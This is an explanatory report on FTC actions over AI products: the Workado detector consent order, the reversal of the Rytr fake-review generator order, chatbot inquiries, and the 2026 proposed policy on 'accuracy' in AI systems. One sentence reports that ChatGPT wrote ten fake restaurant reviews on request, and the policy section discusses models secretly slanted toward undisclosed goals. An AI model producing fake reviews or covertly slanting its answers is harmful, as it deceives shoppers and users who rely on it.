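Workado paid nothing. In the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to challenge the order in court. The FTC could not force Workado to pay, though DoNotPay and accessiBe had agreed to, and the agency did not explain why it settled without a payment. The sums per customer were small. Someone who subscribed for the whole year would have spent about $590, compared with the tens of thousands of dollars that Click Profit charged.

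The order gave Workado 180 days to email everyone it could identify who had paid for the detector, using text written by the FTC. The email had to say that, according to the FTC, Workado lacked proof for the 98% claim, and that the company had stopped making it. The text omits both the 74.5% and the 53.2% figures, so subscribers would not learn from it how badly the model had done in the students' tests. It ends with the hope that customers will use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing". The order does not require Workado to notify people who used only the free version.

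The order lasts 20 years, or longer if the FTC goes to court over a violation, and Workado could owe a civil penalty for each violation. The company must file sworn compliance reports, the first due in August 2026. The threat of penalties probably helps future customers more than refunding a few months' subscriptions would have helped past ones, provided the agency checks that Workado complies.

### The two public comments

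The FTC received two comments on the proposed order. Both supported the case and asked for stronger terms, and the Commission declined every request.

EPIC (2025) wanted Workado to submit its algorithms to independent testing before making any marketing claims about them. It argued that ordinary consumers cannot check how accurate an AI product is and that companies cannot be trusted to check their own. One of its examples was a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis, which a later study found had missed 67% of the patients who developed the condition.

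The FTC replied that evidence can include independent testing, but that the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep records were enough. EPIC's proposal would have made it harder for a company to design a flattering test. It would not by itself have prevented the problem in this case, because the students' results were already independent of Workado. The company allegedly used those results for a purpose they did not fit, which the order addresses directly.

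EPIC also asked the Commission to find that Workado's conduct was unfair as well as deceptive. It argued that customers had paid for a service that could not perform as promised, and that they could not avoid the harm because the company's deception concealed it. The FTC answered that it uses its unfairness power when the facts call for it and that the existing charge suited the conduct. EPIC's argument relied on the deception, so a finding of unfairness would have added little. The refusal is weak evidence that the agency was abandoning its unfairness power, which it had used against Click Profit's threats to reviewers a few months earlier.

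The other comment came from the Center for AI and Digital Policy. According to the FTC's reply, the group also asked for independent testing, and it wanted Workado to

- publish its detectors' effectiveness on its website;
- tell customers that they could cancel;
- report on how it handled the privacy, security and copyright of submitted text.

The FTC itself had described something close to the requested publication. In its May notice inviting comments, it said Workado would have to post a statement of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Neither the *Decision and Order* proposed in April nor the final version contains that requirement, although both still refer to a "Public Statement" provision. Most likely the agency dropped the provision late in the drafting and forgot to correct the notice. It did not mention the discrepancy in its replies. Under the order, Workado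 must produce its evidence within 10 days if the FTC asks for it in writing, but its customers have no right to see it.

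## What the FTC stopped pursuing, and how its AI work widened again in 2026

In December 2025, four months after it made the Workado order final, the FTC canceled its 2024 order against Rytr, another company that sold AI writing software. Ferguson, who was chairman by then, had voted against the Rytr case as a commissioner.

### Rytr's review generator

Rytr's subscribers could pay $29 a month to generate unlimited text for 43 purposes, including emails, blog posts and, from April 2021, "Testimonial & Review". To get a review, a user picked a language and a tone, typed a few keywords and asked for up to three versions, and the software made up the rest. In one example from the FTC complaint, a user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo" and received a testimonial claiming that the reviewer's dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat.

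The agency alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. Even if these groups overlap, they account for at least 380,000 reviews. One subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or about 1,260 a day. Another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

The majority brought two charges, "means and instrumentalities" and unfairness. It argued that shoppers could not tell fake reviews from real ones, so the fakes would lead them to waste money and would take sales from honest competitors. It saw no legitimate benefit in a generator of unlimited false reviews to offset this harm.

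Rytr had already withdrawn its review-generating feature when it settled. The terms in the Federal Register (2024) banned it for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. They required compliance reports but no payment.

Business groups objected, and TechNet, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, argued that the precedent could be applied to makers of word processors and graphics editors, according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*. When the FTC (2024) made the order final on December 16, 2024, it replied that the case was confined to its facts and that merely offering a review generator was not illegal. Yet the order barred Rytr from offering one even with safeguards. Consumer groups had asked the agency to restrict bulk requests as well. The agency kept the ban without adding that limit, though the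 limit alone might have dealt with the worst use while leaving people free to draft a single honest review.

### The two dissents

Ferguson and Holyoak each wrote a dissent and joined the other's. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) addressed the deception charge. The theory behind the charge dates to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that sold clothing falsely labeled as wool. The retailers who bought it knew the truth but their customers did not, and the Court held the company responsible. Ferguson argued that the FTC had since used the theory mostly against two kinds of supplier, neither of which described Rytr: those whose product had no honest use, such as punch boards for illegal lotteries, and those who wrote misleading sales material for others to repeat.

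In his view, the seller of a product with both honest and dishonest uses could be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to break the law. Otherwise the FTC could pursue the makers of pencils, printers and Microsoft Word. He compared the case with the Supreme Court's 1984 Betamax decision, under which video recorders did not violate copyright law merely because people could use them to copy television programs illegally.

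Ferguson also thought it was too early for aggressive regulation of a technology that neither its critics nor its promoters understood well, and he saw a First Amendment problem in punishing a company for a product that helps people speak. But he wrote that he might have supported the complaint if the tool really had no more than trivial legitimate uses.

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) argued that the injury was speculative because the FTC had not identified a single Rytr review that anyone had posted. She also thought the majority had ignored the benefits of a drafting aid. For example, a dog owner who read the invented line about shedding might remember that the pet was shedding more and correct the review. More broadly, she objected to making law through settlements, because companies change their behavior in response to theories that a court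 might reject.

Holyoak's account of a customer correcting a first draft is plausible for many subscribers, but not for the one who generated 1,260 reviews a day. The majority might have been able to fill a gap in its own case by searching review sites for the generated text. Its staff had the text of at least some of the reviews, but nothing in the complaint suggests that they searched for it.

### The reversal

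On January 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for an AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July. The plan directed the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration, and to review its past orders and change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Rytr reversal, on December 22, was the first FTC action to carry out the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

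The FTC would normally have had to give Rytr notice and 30 days to answer, but Rytr consented, so the commissioners could act at once. Nobody in the proceeding had a reason to defend the old order, and the commissioners voted 2-0.

In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and Meador concluded that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation. They listed three situations in which a supplier may be liable for its customers' deception and found that Rytr's conduct matched none. Consumer Reports (2024) had supported the original case in a public comment that contains a counterargument on each point.

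| When a supplier is liable | Older example | FTC's view of Rytr in 2025 | Consumer Reports' view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It provides deceptive marketing material | A supplier's misleading list prices, which retailers repeated | Rytr created none; its customers might have | Rytr's software invented the anecdotes |
| Its product is inherently deceptive | Punch boards for illegal lotteries | Users could edit a first draft | The form left little room for a user's real experience |
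| It knows, or has reason to know, of the deception | A clockmaker whose licensee misused its trademark | No allegation that Rytr knew anyone had published false reviews | Rytr's records showed thousands of reviews for the same products |

The commissioners largely followed Holyoak on unfairness. Their finding about innovation depended almost entirely on their reading of the law. They reasoned that an order that corrected no violation had no benefit, so its burden was undue. They named no product that the order had stopped or delayed.

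The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) called the decision "a green light for scammers". This goes too far, because a business that posts fake reviews still violates an FTC rule issued in 2024. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) noted that the agency also sent companies a letter about complying with that rule. The law firm read the decision and the letter together as a shift in focus from the technology that could produce fake reviews to the people who publish them.

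Consumer Reports had made a more careful case for holding Rytr responsible. It argued that the FTC did not have to wait for a published review because the statute covers practices "likely to cause" injury. The agency had also long required companies to guard against misuse by outsiders. It had brought nearly a hundred data-security cases on this basis and won a case against Qchex, a service that let customers create checks on any bank account without adequate safeguards against fraud.

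Under this approach, a company must take precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent, but it is not liable for everything its users do. Rytr could have capped the number of reviews per product or watched for abuse. ChatGPT also wrote ten fake restaurant reviews when Consumer Reports asked for them, but the organization still thought general-purpose systems deserved different treatment because they have many valuable uses and their developers would find it expensive to anticipate every bad one.

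This is a good answer to the comparison with pencils, because a pencil maker cannot see what its customers write, whereas Rytr had records of subscribers ordering reviews by the thousand. But the FTC never showed that a Rytr review had reached a shopper, or that anyone at Rytr had looked at the records. In the Qchex case, fraudsters had used the service to draw checks on other people's accounts. Ferguson and Meador had fairly good reason to find the Rytr complaint poorly supported. They had less reason to treat the tool as harmless, and they could have told staff to look for published reviews and bring a better case.

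### Whether enforcement narrowed

Most of Khan's AI cases depended only on deception. Besides Rytr, the clearest exception is the December 2023 case over Rite Aid's facial recognition. The agency alleged that the system, meant to identify suspected shoplifters, produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

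The total depends on what counts as an AI case. TechFreedom (2024), a technology policy group, pointed out that the FTC mentioned AI in its Rite Aid press release but not in its complaint. A broader count would also include privacy cases such as the 2023 case against Ring, the doorbell-camera company, which partly concerned the use of customers' videos to train algorithms.

Rytr and Rite Aid are also less alike than counting them together suggests. Rite Aid used the technology itself, and the alleged injuries had already happened, so the main objections in the Rytr dissents would not apply. Neither Ferguson nor Holyoak had joined the Commission at the time of the Rite Aid case, so there is no record of how they would have voted. The Rytr reversal therefore leaves room for another case like Rite Aid, though Hogan Lovells expected the agency to want evidence of harm before using its unfairness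 power (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*).

The FTC seems to have brought no such case in 2025. The AI cases it filed that year were about what sellers had told buyers, apart from side issues such as Click Profit's threats to reviewers. But one year is a short period to judge by. The FTC announced its Rite Aid case more than three years after the company stopped using its system in 2020.

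Ferguson's record on chatbots is harder to classify. On January 16, 2025, days before the change of administration, the outgoing majority referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department, citing risks to young users. Ferguson objected that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he also objected to the timing, accusing the departing administration of forcing through an "unpopular agenda" in its final hours.

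In September 2025, however, the FTC under Ferguson ordered seven companies, including Snap, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots and limit harm to children and teenagers. The agency used its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting a violation. Such a study is not enforcement and imposes no new duties on chatbot companies. Still, many of the questions were about the products' effects on children, which an agency interested only in false advertising would have had little reason to ask about.

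"Narrowed" therefore fairly describes a modest change in the cases the FTC filed in 2025 and its position on toolmakers, but it doesn't describe the agency's interests well.

### The 2026 policy proposal

In August 2026, the FTC announced that Cox Media Group and two other firms would pay $930,000 over "Active Listening", a marketing service that supposedly used AI to target advertising based on what people said near their devices. Like the earlier cases, this one was about what a seller claimed its AI could do.

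A policy statement that the agency had proposed on July 1, again by a 2-0 vote, was much more ambitious. Trump had directed the FTC in December 2025 to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Its response was the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The reasoning has three steps:

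1. Consumers expect accurate answers from AI systems, and the companies' marketing encourages them to.
2. A company that deliberately steers its system toward some other goal, such as an ideological one, without telling users may therefore be deceiving them.
3. Complying with a state law is no defense, and federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it.

The FTC supported the first step by quoting Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. The agency also cited a figure that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking. Its main example of a state law was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it said "appears to coerce" companies into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideology.

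The proposal covers deliberate design choices but not hallucinations, which are a model's unintended false statements. A company may be able to avoid liability by disclosing what its model is designed to do. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* described the proposal as extending deception law from false statements about AI products to how companies design and optimize their models.

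This theory is reasonable in some cases. Omissions can be deceptive, and a company that promised neutral answers while secretly slanting them would be an ordinary target for the FTC. But it is hard to decide what counts as slanted. "Accurate" is a much vaguer promise than the percentage Workado advertised, which anyone could compare with test results, and many questions people ask chatbots have no agreed answer. Developers also choose the training data and reward some kinds of answer over others, so there is no unsteered model to use as a standard. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argued that the agency had misunderstood both how companies build these systems and what "accurate" means.

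The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group known as EFF, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal in a joint comment with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future. The groups argued that

- the First Amendment does not allow the government to judge which lawful AI answers are accurate enough;
- the FTC cannot override state law unless Congress gives it that power, which Congress has not done here;
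- the standard is so vague that officials could use it to pressure companies into favoring the administration's views.

The FTC conceded that the "exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw", which supported their last point.

Critics also questioned whether Colorado's law makes AI less accurate. According to EFF, the law applies to automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, health care and insurance. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputed the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. If an employer trains a hiring tool on the decisions of managers who regularly turned down capable women, the tool will learn to underrate women. Correcting this would make it better at predicting how well applicants would do the job. Some corrections may reduce accuracy,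 but that has to be shown for each system.

Opposition also came from outside civil-liberties and consumer groups. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that such a broad reading of Section 5 would greatly expand the FTC's authority over speech. It noted that the administration had other ways to challenge state laws, including the constitutional doctrine against state burdens on interstate commerce. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, objected that a system that departed from a government-chosen truth would become "presumptively deceptive" unless the company disclosed the departure.

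Some of the best arguments against the proposal come from Ferguson's own Rytr dissent. He wrote that Congress had not given the FTC the power to regulate AI, and that the agency "should not bend the law to get at AI". He could answer that Rytr had misled nobody, whereas the proposal concerns what companies lead their own customers to believe. That difference is real, but the First Amendment concern he raised in 2024 remains, since Rytr helped people write and the 2026 proposal concerns what the AI itself writes. Comments closed on July 31, 2026. The proposal becomes agency policy only if the commissioners approve a final version, which would not bind a court.

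### The investigation of AI developers

Axios and CBS News reported that the FTC was also investigating the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, along with METR, an organization that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The investigation was confirmed in September 2026, and in October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents. In 2025, by contrast, the FTC had pursued sellers of online stores and marketing software. A demand for documents is not an accusation and does not commit the agency to bringing a case.
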